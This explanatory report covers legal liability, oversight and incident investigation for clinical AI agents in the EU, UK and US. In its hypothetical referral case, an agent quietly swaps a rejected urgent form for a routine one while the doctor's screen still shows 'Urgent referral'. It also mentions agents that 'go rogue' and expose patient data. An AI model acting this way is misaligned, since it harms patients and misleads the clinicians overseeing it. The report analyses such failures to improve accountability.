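The EU's AI Act places duties on both the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, such as a hospital. These duties apply in full only to high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical AI counts as high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most such products. Software that recommends or orders drug doses would normally need that assessment.

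The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. An approval screen that displayed one dose while the agent ordered another would make these requirements very hard to meet.

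The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell staff before introducing a high-risk system at work.

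Neither article requires a doctor to approve each prescription. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, so checking a sample of outputs might be enough for some tasks. The Act also does not specify how many renewals one doctor can safely review. A regulator could argue that reviewing forty in one sitting leaves a doctor without the "necessary support", but a hospital would not know the limit in advance.

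None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Duties for a separate list of high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

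Agents already on the market before the new date need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rules could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the medical device rules the main framework, with the AI Act applying to devices only to a limited extent.

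The AI Act could help an injured patient win a case, because a product's failure to meet mandatory safety requirements can be evidence that it was defective. The Act does not itself provide for compensation.

### Revised product liability in the EU

The patient in the lisinopril case would have an easier claim against the developer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. According to Inside Privacy, the directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. He would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A mismatch between the dose approved and the dose ordered would be strong evidence of a defect.

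The doctor's failure to open the second tab would not reduce the patient's claim. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the injured person full compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The developer could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital, but could not use a contract to limit what it owed the patient.

To help establish what happened inside the software, the directive also lets courts order the developer to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, present it in an understandable form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a court may presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The patient must still show that the defect or the link is likely, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

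A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for purely financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A patient who lost €2,000 because the agent delayed an insurance claim would need a different legal basis to recover the money. So would a patient who wanted to sue the hospital for poor oversight, because the directive covers defective products, not careless medical care.

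The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so they will not cover most agents that hospitals already use. An agent that a hospital installed in 2025 would generally stay under the old rules, where it was disputed whether software counted as a product. A later update that substantially changed the agent could bring it under the new rules.

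Countries also had to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were behind. When Reed Smith reviewed progress with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient injured by a new agent might have to rely on the old law until parliament acts.

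The EU planned a separate law to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, which could have helped patients who sued hospitals. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

### The UK position

The UK has relied on existing law instead of adopting its own version of the AI Act. Software with a medical purpose can count as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. In England, NHS safety standards also require the manufacturer of a health IT system to assess its clinical risks, and the organisation that installs it to assess the risks of using it locally. In the lisinopril case, both assessments should have considered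 what would happen if the order did not match the screen.

The patient's negligence claim would resemble the US one, but English courts use a different test for the standard of care. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion has a logical basis. Evidence that many doctors approve renewals from a summary would therefore help the doctor, unless the court found the practice illogical. An NHS hospital is normally liable for its staff's negligence, and a state-backed scheme pays the compensation, so the doctor would be unlikely to pay it herself.

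The claim against the developer would be less certain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. It is unclear whether that includes software that a hospital uses over the internet. The Law Commission announced a review of the Act in 2025, partly because of such questions.

Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the UK, has to implement the EU's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a stronger claim against the developer than a patient in Liverpool injured by the same AI agent.

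## Whether responsibility should follow control

In the example of the 40 mg order, the doctor approved 10 mg of lisinopril and the agent ordered four times as much. She could still face a malpractice claim and an investigation by her licensing board. Many doctors, and some philosophers and lawyers, think this is unjust. Their argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an error only if they could have known about it and prevented it.
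2. Clinicians who review an agent's work often can't do either.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold them fully accountable for the agent's errors.
4. Doing so may not protect patients, because the threat of blame cannot help a doctor see a hidden error, and it takes pressure off the people who could have prevented it.

### The responsibility gap, the crumple zone and the liability sink

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that manufacturers and operators are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns can change its own rules during use, so perhaps nobody meets that condition. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility could not cover some of the harm they do.

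This argument is weaker for clinical agents than it looks. A developer cannot predict which prescription renewals its agent will get wrong, but it can estimate the error rate through testing. If the agent orders the wrong dose once in 10,000 renewals and hospitals use it for a million, the developer should expect about 100 wrong orders. The people at the company who chose to release the agent knowing this can fairly be asked to defend their decision.

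In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worried that people would blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the blame fell on them. The approval screen in the lisinopril case had a similar flaw, because it showed the dose the agent was supposed to order and not the one it ordered.

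Tom Lawton and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to medical law in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They feared that clinicians would draw liability away from AI systems as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. The clinician's role could shrink to a quick "sense check" while her legal exposure stayed the same. They also worried about clinicians' distress when a patient is harmed. They argued that the risk exists but did not measure it, and there have been too few court cases about clinical AI to know how often clinicians actually absorb liability for it.

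### Testing the argument

The first step is at least as old as Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that force and ignorance can excuse an action. But he made an exception for drunkenness, since a drunk man is to blame for his own ignorance. By the same reasoning, a doctor who volunteers to approve renewals she knows she won't have time to read is to blame for volunteering, even if she could not have caught a particular error. If her employer set the pace and she had no say in it, most of the blame belongs to her managers.

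The first step is also about blame, but liability does not always require blame. A hospital, for example, can be vicariously liable for its staff's errors without being at fault itself. A doctor's insurer could in principle pay for an agent's errors without anyone thinking less of the doctor. But US insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, so the payment may be on her record even if she paid none of it herself. Hospitals check the Data Bank before they let a doctor work there.

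Whether the second step is true depends on the error. If a laboratory filed another patient's potassium result in the chart, even a careful reviewer would probably miss it. If the approval screen showed "40 mg" beside a current prescription for 10 mg, the clinician had a fair chance to notice.

The hardest errors to judge are those a doctor could have found with more time. A clinic might give her 30 minutes to check 40 prescription renewals when a proper check takes three minutes, so she can properly check only ten. If an error in one of the other 30 injures a patient, an expert can truthfully testify that she would have found it in three minutes. That testimony is misleading because she could not have spent three minutes on all 40.

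Doctors in the experiments missed most of the faulty drafts, but this does not prove that they were unable to catch them. The third step therefore holds when errors are hidden or workloads are impossible, but it does not excuse a doctor who had the time and information but didn't look.

The fourth step, about incentives, resembles an argument in Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding text of law and economics. Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the lisinopril case, a program that blocks orders differing from the approved dose might cost the developer $50,000. If doctors instead spent another 30 seconds on each of a million renewals, the extra work would take about 8,300 hours and cost $1.25 million at $150 an hour, and they would still miss some mismatches. If only the doctors are liable, the developer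 has little financial reason to write the program unless its customers demand it.

Large hospitals can demand it, but a clinic with four doctors usually has to accept the standard product and contract.

Evidence that liability makes doctors safer is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Michelle Mello and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care. This supports the fourth step, but it is also a reason to expect less from developer liability. A company may respond better to liability than individual doctors do, because it can fix an error once for every patient, but the review did not test that.

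### Residents, laboratories and a named doctor

One reply is that doctors already answer for work they supervise. An attending physician is accountable for a resident's patients without repeating every examination. But she can ask the resident how sure he is about a potassium result, and she knows his weaknesses from months of working with him. The reviewers in the g-AMIE study couldn't ask the agent questions, and a supplier can change an agent's behaviour overnight with an update.

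Doctors also rely on work that they do not supervise. A doctor who prescribes based on a blood test does not rerun the test, and few people would blame her if the laboratory had mixed up two samples. This trust is reasonable because US laboratories must be certified, most must pass regular proficiency tests, and they answer for their own mistakes. Most current agents are more like a new resident whom nobody is allowed to question. An agent would have a better claim to be treated like a laboratory if its developer had measured its error rate and accepted liability.

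Another reply is that patients need a named person. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a decision to which many people contributed. If a doctor, a hospital and two software companies share responsibility for an error, each can send the patient to the others. A named doctor can tell him what happened, stop the wrong prescription and arrange a kidney test.

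This is a good reason to give every patient a named doctor, but it does not show that the doctor should be liable for the agent's mistakes. She can explain her own part and correct the treatment while the hospital and the developer answer for theirs. A doctor who fears that she alone will be held liable may also be less willing to speak openly to the patient.

### The argument in *The BMJ*

Toro-Tobon and colleagues brought these concerns to a general medical audience in May 2026. They argue that the clinician-in-the-loop model is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The model came from engineering, and they say it relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can also detect errors in complex software.

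Their opening example is an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right.

The example shows that overriding AI can have bad consequences even for a doctor who is confident in her own judgement. The mock-jury experiments support this, since participants were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct AI finding. But the endocrinologist can look at the scan and form her own opinion, so she has much more control than a doctor who approves the result of an agent's searches without seeing them. The case against holding doctors fully accountable is therefore stronger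 when they use agents than when they use the tool in the example.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues also state that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. That is too broad as a description of the law, because the FDA has authorised autonomous eye screening and the EU's AI Act allows other forms of oversight. Their argument also doesn't imply that hospitals should drop clinician review, since a reviewer who catches a third of the errors still helps patients. But it is a mistake to treat review as a guarantee and spend less on testing because of it.

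### The American Medical Association's proposals

The AMA has long held that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm, a principle its delegates endorsed in 2019. According to Nashville Medical News, the delegates added that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept" liability for system failure or misdiagnosis. They also said that anyone who requires the use of AI should bear all the applicable liability.

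The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, published in November 2024, also says that physicians remain "ultimately responsible for the appropriate selection and use" of medical products. A doctor who says she did not understand the software will probably weaken her defence, and relying on a tool whose developer discloses little is likely to increase her risk. A speaker on an AMA panel went further and told doctors that they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics.

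By July 2025, the AMA was asking the federal government to support limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. It published two frameworks in October 2026, while industry groups were issuing their own guidance on agents because there were no federal rules (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The main principle of the first framework is that agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). A hospital that followed this principle would not let an agent send renewals on its own just because the agent was approved to draft them.

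The second framework, released on 29 October, covers responsibility for the decisions, actions and failures of clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*), the reasoning is that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment.

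*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Even if a legislature made developers liable for wrong orders, these clauses could pass the cost back to clinics.

In November, the AMA turned the principle into proposals for federal and state laws, as Bettelheim describes. The table compares these proposals with the AMA's earlier position.

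| Party | Position in 2019–2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | Select and use tools appropriately, and understand them | Legal protection if they use a product as intended |
| Developers | Accept liability for failures of autonomous systems and insure against it | Carry adequate liability insurance by law, and disclose limitations and performance data |
| Organisations that require a tool | Bear all applicable liability | Bear responsibility for harmful errors that result from the required use |

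The earlier demand on developers was limited to autonomous systems, but the protection for physicians that Bettelheim reports is not, so it could also apply when a doctor approves a draft. In one of the AMA's examples, a plausible treatment recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check those inputs. The association wants patients in such cases to claim against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system, rather than against the doctor for malpractice.

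The rule on mandated tools is the easiest part to defend, because a doctor who cannot refuse an agent, choose another or slow it down has very little control over its errors. The 2019 policy also opposed penalties for doctors who chose not to use AI. However, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard of care could come to include AI. A doctor might then face a claim for declining a tool that her colleagues use.

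Protection for doctors who use a product "as intended" is less reliable than it sounds, because the developer largely decides what the intended use is. If the manual tells doctors to verify every order, a doctor who skips one check is not using the agent as intended, and she loses her protection in the case where she needs it. A law could avoid this by protecting doctors who acted reasonably given the time and information they had. Courts would then have to decide what was reasonable, much as they do now.

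Critics could also object that the profession wants to keep its authority and give up the liability that comes with it. In another November statement, the AMA clearly distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine, and insisted that nobody should call AI a doctor. Keeping authority is compatible with giving up liability, up to a point. A surgeon decides whether a patient needs an artificial hip, but the manufacturer is liable if a badly made hip breaks. The analogy fails when a hospital uses a doctor specifically to catch the software's errors, because finding the defect is then part of her job.

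### What hospitals, developers and patients want

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform, because many systems are too opaque for hospitals to find the flaws themselves. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that hospitals also worry about agents that "go rogue", leave the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' private information.

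Their argument is strong for faults in the model but weaker for faults in how a hospital uses it. The hospital decides which records the agent can read, how many renewals each doctor reviews and who receives escalations at night. A developer can reasonably argue that it should not pay when a hospital switches off a warning or gives one doctor forty cases in half an hour. An AI laboratory that supplies only the underlying language model is even further removed from the patient, and may not know that the model is being used for prescriptions. Developers can also argue that open-ended liability would raise prices or keep useful products off the market.

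AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, reasonably argues against monitoring duties that are out of proportion to risk, since a low-risk scheduling tool should not be subject to the same rules as a prescribing agent. But if liability depends on what a company knew, a company may be able to reduce its liability by monitoring less. A fair rule would also cover what the company could have learned from reasonable monitoring. Requiring developers to disclose performance data, as the AMA demands, would help, since a hospital that had the data could no longer claim that it had no way to see the risk.

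Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He was speaking about AI generally, so hospitals cannot count on the same result for clinical agents.

Patients have different interests from all of these groups. An injured patient needs someone who can pay, a claim he can afford to prove, and an explanation. He has little interest in which company's software copied the old dose. The AMA's plan would help him if lawmakers adopted all of it, because he could sue an insured developer instead of the doctor. If a state passed only the protection for doctors, he might be left with a claim against a start-up with no money.

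US lawyers who represent injured patients have long opposed laws that limit malpractice claims. In 2022, the European consumer federation BEUC argued that people harmed by AI should not have to prove fault, because they rarely have access to the evidence.

### Four ways to pay for harm

The options for reform differ in who pays the patient and in who then has a reason to prevent the next error.

| Option | Who pays | Who has a reason to prevent errors | Main weakness |
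| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared liability | Each party according to its share of the fault | Everyone, though each can hope that others will act | Dividing the fault is slow and expensive |
| Developer liability | The developer, and its customers through higher prices | Mainly the developer | Hospitals may neglect review |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to the policy's limit | The insured party, if premiums reflect its error rate | New agents have no claims history |
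| No-fault compensation | A public or industry fund | Nobody in particular, unless contributions reflect error rates | Safe products may subsidise dangerous ones |

Shared liability follows control most closely. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering it, and he took Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible sign that technology companies would accept part of the risk. The details of how liability is shared can greatly change how much a patient collects. If the developer in the earlier example of a $600,000 award were bankrupt, a patient in a state that limits each defendant to its own share would collect only the hospital's $180,000.

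Developer liability would build the cost of errors into the agent's price. If an agent seriously injured one patient in every 100,000 renewals and each injury cost $600,000, the developer would have to charge an extra $6 per renewal. A rival with half the error rate could charge $3 less, which gives developers a strong reason to write better software. However, a hospital that no longer paid for errors might cut review from three minutes to ten seconds, so it would need to stay liable for its own negligence.

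Insurance makes sure that money is available to pay claims, so it suits small developers better than liability alone. It prevents errors only if the insurer can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. An insurer that charges the developers of both the same premium gives neither a reason to improve, although it could refuse to cover an agent that its developer had not tested.

No-fault compensation has precedents in medicine. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making vaccines. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds the program, and people with a covered injury do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A similar program funded by a levy on agents' actions could pay patients sooner and collect reports of injuries in one place. Patients would still have to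 show that the agent caused the harm, which is difficult when, for example, a man who already has kidney disease develops further kidney damage.

New Zealand has a broader scheme that compensates patients for injuries from medical treatment, and they generally cannot sue for compensation. But the law defines these as injuries from treatment given by, or at the direction of, a registered health professional, so injuries caused by an agent that prescribed without one might not be covered.

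Lawmakers could combine these options by having one party pay the patient first and then recover money from the others. In the lisinopril case, the hospital or its insurer would pay the man with the broken hip, and the developer would reimburse its share. He would need to make only one claim, and the developer would still have a reason to fix the software. This would work only if the contract did not cap or cancel the reimbursement, and if the hospital could show whether the 40 mg came from the agent, the connection to its records or the doctor.

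## Records, monitoring and investigation of errors

A hospital that wants a developer to reimburse it for the developer's share of a claim has to show where the error began. An agent can take dozens of steps that nobody watches, so the agent has to log each one as it happens. Bellibatlu's tests of repeated orders showed that the same inputs can lead to different actions, so running the agent again later may not reproduce the error.

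### Reconstructing a wrong referral

Suppose a 61-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has seen blood in her urine, which can be a sign of bladder cancer. The doctor asks the clinic's agent for an urgent referral to a urologist, reads the letter it drafts, corrects a date and approves it. The hospital receives a routine referral. The woman waits 14 weeks instead of two, and by then a tumour has grown into the muscle of her bladder.

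| Record | What an investigator needs to know | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | What did the doctor ask for? | "Urology, urgent: visible blood in urine" |
| Data read | Did the agent have the right facts? | The correct note, but no kidney test from the past three months |
| Version of the model and its instructions | Was this the agent the clinic had tested? | The supplier had updated the model nine days earlier |
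| Tools used and their replies | Where did the priority change? | The hospital's system rejected the urgent form because the kidney test was missing, and the agent then sent the routine form |
| Final action | What did the hospital receive? | A routine referral at 14:07 |
| What the doctor saw | Could she have noticed? | "Urgent referral" before she approved it, "Referral sent" afterwards |
| What the doctor changed | Did she cause the error? | One date in the letter |

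The tool replies show that the agent worked around a rejected form when it should have stopped and told the doctor. Without those replies, an investigator would probably conclude that the doctor herself had picked the wrong priority.

The update may have caused this. To find out, the clinic could run both versions many times on the same case. If the old version stopped in 49 of 50 runs and the new one in only 12, the update would be the likely cause. The clinic could also search its logs for other urgent forms that the hospital had rejected. If it found 11 more patients with routine referrals, it could phone them that day, without waiting to settle who was at fault.

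The log needs to include a copy of the data as the agent read it. If it only links to the chart, and a laboratory corrects a result on Thursday, an investigator will see the corrected value beside a decision the agent made on Monday.

The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Ben (2026), in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, points out that language models write fluent rationales that do not faithfully describe how they reached an output. If the agent had written that a routine referral was suitable because the symptoms were stable, investigators would need to examine that explanation as they would any other output.

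### What a signature proves

The doctor gave the referral a reasonable review and signed it, but the agent then changed its priority. A signature records that a check took place. El Arab and colleagues argue that for oversight to be effective, the reviewer also needs enough information, time and competence, and a practical way to stop the process.

Viewing times can add to this evidence by ruling out a careful review, but they cannot confirm one. A 900-word transcript takes about four minutes to read, so a nurse who signed it eight seconds after opening it did not read it all. If it was on her screen for four minutes, she may have read it or she may have been on the phone. An edit is better evidence of review, because the doctor who corrected the date must have read at least that line. A lack of edits does not by itself show that the draft went unread, since it may have been correct.

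Timestamps are less reliable for estimating how long a review took. Nurses had to attest all 1,606 calls made by the pre-procedure phone agent in El Arab's review, and the researchers estimated the nurses' time from when they signed the reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more between signatures. The estimate could therefore include a 20-minute break and would exclude a difficult call that took a nurse 45 minutes to review.

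### Do the logs put clinicians under surveillance?

Clinicians have good reason to worry about these records. A manager could rank doctors by seconds per approval and pressure the slow ones. A patient's lawyer could show a jury the eight seconds without mentioning the 39 other cases in the queue. Doctors who know they are being timed may leave documents open to look thorough, which would make the data useless. They may also accept doubtful outputs if they think overrides count against them.

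But the logs can also protect clinicians. In the referral case, they are the only evidence that clears the doctor. If a clinic gave her 40 renewals to approve in half an hour, the logs would show that the schedule made proper review impossible. Record systems already timestamp much of what clinicians do, so it is more useful to debate who may see the data and why. A hospital could give its monitoring team only department totals and open a person's log only to investigate an incident, letting that person see the log and comment on it.

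An AI agent's logs might be used in court. US federal law protects reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse data on incidents, but not records that exist separately, such as the patient's chart.

### How long the law requires hospitals to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These duties start in August 2028 for medical devices.

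Six months is too short a time to keep the logs needed to investigate many medical errors. The woman with bladder cancer waited more than three months for her first appointment and might not learn about the rejected form for a year. In England, a patient usually has three years to bring a claim after learning of an injury. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence that its doctor had asked for an urgent referral. Keeping the logs for as long as the medical record would be safer.

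US privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act require hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, mainly to protect that information. A log showing that the agent opened the woman's chart at 14:05 would serve that purpose, but it would not explain why the referral became routine.

### Approving an agent and naming its owner

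England's clinical safety standard for organisations that use health software, DCB0160, requires a hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The hospital must keep a hazard log of the ways the software could harm patients, and prepare a safety case before the software goes live. It must also record safety incidents and reassess the risks when the software changes. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer. For the referral agent, the hazard log might include "hospital rejects urgent form", with the safeguard that the agent stops and alerts the doctor.

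The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor in the United States, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends formal governance, continuing quality checks, and confidential reporting of safety events. It is voluntary, so it has much less force than the English standards.

A committee can approve an agent without anyone being in charge of it afterwards. Yang, in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warns that it is hard to establish who is accountable when harm comes from a combination of the model, the local setup and the way staff use it. The framework would therefore make approval conditional on a document that names who is responsible for local testing, monitoring, incident review and training, and who may suspend the system. This is sensible, provided the named person has the power to act, so that a safety officer,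 for example, can switch off an agent without the finance director's permission.

The hospital also needs a complete list of its agents, because nobody will be monitoring an agent that a department installed on its own initiative. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes unauthorised agents as a new danger to patients' personal information.

### Monitoring, updates and shutdown

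Dinc and Ardic recommend tracking how often clinicians override an agent and looking for abnormal patterns of action. Suppose doctors normally override 4% of the agent's 1,000 referrals a week, or 40. If cases are independent, chance alone will rarely move the weekly number more than three standard deviations from 40:

40 ± 3 × √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 40 ± 19.

A week with 65 overrides should therefore trigger an investigation. A week with 15 should too, because the low count may mean that the doctors have stopped checking rather than that the agent has improved.

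Override rates are a poor measure of rare errors and of errors that doctors cannot see. If an update raised the rate of dangerous referrals from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000, the clinic would go from one dangerous referral every ten weeks to one every two weeks. The override count would barely change, and in the bladder cancer case the doctor had nothing to override. The clinic could catch more of these errors by testing each update on a fixed set of difficult cases, including rejected forms, before accepting it. It would need a contract that gives it notice of updates and time to run the tests.

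Regulators are also adapting to software that changes after approval. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded that current approaches mostly suit static products, while AI products may change rapidly and perform differently in different settings. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, and the medicines regulator promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by the end of December.

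A hospital should also measure how quickly staff respond to an AI system. Ben cites a study of alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, covering 590,736 patients. When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower. Clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patients, so speed may not explain the whole difference, but an unusually slow ward would still be worth investigating.

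When a hospital shuts down an agent, it needs a list of unfinished tasks and enough staff to complete them by hand. If it stops a referral agent partway through the day, for example, some letters may exist only as drafts, and some patients may already have messages promising an appointment. The hospital should also withdraw the agent's access to its systems, so that the agent can't send anything else from a task already in progress.

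### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score rather than an agent, is a good example of a failure that nobody had a clear duty to find. It used hospital records to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

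University of Michigan researchers then tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. Ben reports that they found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The results imply that in every 1,000 hospitalisations, the model raised alerts for about 180 patients, of whom only 22 had sepsis, and missed another 44 patients who had it. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* notes that Epic disputed the findings.

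A nurse at the bedside could hardly have discovered this, because she saw one alert at a time and a missed case produced no alert. The hospital could have discovered it much more easily by comparing a year of alerts with a year of diagnoses.

Ben argues that even publication of the results did not give Epic or the hospitals a named, time-limited duty to respond. A manufacturer's corrective-action procedures cover faults in its own product. They did not cover the hospitals' failure to test the model on their own patients, or the hospitals' choices about alert thresholds and who should respond. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, gives the model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", where laws exist but responsibilities are unclear or nobody carries them out.

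Epic later replaced the model. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports that the new version separates patients with and without sepsis much better, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, but that only 13% to 26% of its alerts are correct. The replacement also gave hospitals more work because they had to test it locally, choose new thresholds and decide how to interpret records made under the old version. The published evidence cannot rule out that Epic and some hospitals had dealt with the problem privately.

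A similar failure could be harder to find in an agent. Sepsis usually leads to a diagnosis that researchers can count, but if an agent sends a referral with the wrong priority, the resulting delay may look like any other long wait.

### From incident report to redress

In England, the clinic that sent the wrong referral would report it to the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service. If the harm was serious enough, the legal duty of candour would require the clinic to tell the woman what had happened, apologise and follow up in writing. It could tell her straight away that her doctor had asked for an urgent referral and the software had sent a routine one, even if engineers had not yet worked out why.

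When a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, US hospitals must report it within 10 working days. A referral agent may not legally be a device, so this rule might not apply. Hospitals can also report such cases voluntarily. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its problem reporting network to AI errors and malfunctions (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

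The clinic then has to correct the woman's record and every document that repeats the error. If the urologist's letter describes her as a "routine referral", another doctor may later assume that her symptoms were mild.

If the agent is a medical device, US rules require its maker to analyse the cause of an error and check that the correction works. But Ben points out that the maker must do this review for its own quality system and auditors, not for the patient or doctor who complained. Ben proposes that institutions decide in advance who must answer each type of concern and by when, and treat a missing answer as a failure in itself. Even a full explanation would not settle compensation, which depends on who is liable.

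Nobody seems to have studied whether any of this works for clinical agents. None of the 28 reports that El Arab and colleagues reviewed compared accountability arrangements or evaluated incident response or redress after an AI error. Hospitals may have procedures that the reports did not mention. A hospital could test its procedures with a drill in which the safety team plants a wrong referral for a fictitious patient and measures how long staff take to notice it, stop the agent, find similar cases and prepare an explanation for the patient.

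### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published investigation of a patient injured by a clinical agent. The closest cases involve ambient scribes. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England found such errors, and that 27 scribes were in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has begun investigating the technology in hospitals.

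The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. Few hospitals had agents in live use during this period, and Yang argues that reporting systems designed for single incidents detect gradual deterioration poorly. Referrals also get lost when no AI is involved, and the same investigations body published an interim report on lost electronic referrals in October (Patient Safety Learning's *HSSIB Interim report* (2026)). Unless the incident form has a field for whether an agent handled the referral, staff could record the woman's 14-week wait as an ordinary delay.

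## Clinician workload with AI-written notes and messages

Ambient scribes and tools that draft replies to patients mostly write text rather than act, and a clinician reads, corrects, and signs or sends what they write. They are relevant to agents because researchers have studied their effect on workload in randomised trials, which are still very rare for agents, and because checking a drafted note is the kind of verification work that an agent would give a doctor. Most clinicians in these studies felt that their work had become easier, but the logged time savings were usually small.

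### From writing to checking

Doctors usually type while the patient talks, or write the note later from memory. An AI scribe drafts the note from a recording of the visit. The doctor asks for the patient's consent, starts the recording on her phone and finds the draft in the record soon after the visit. She avoids most of the typing and much of the effort of remembering what the patient said.

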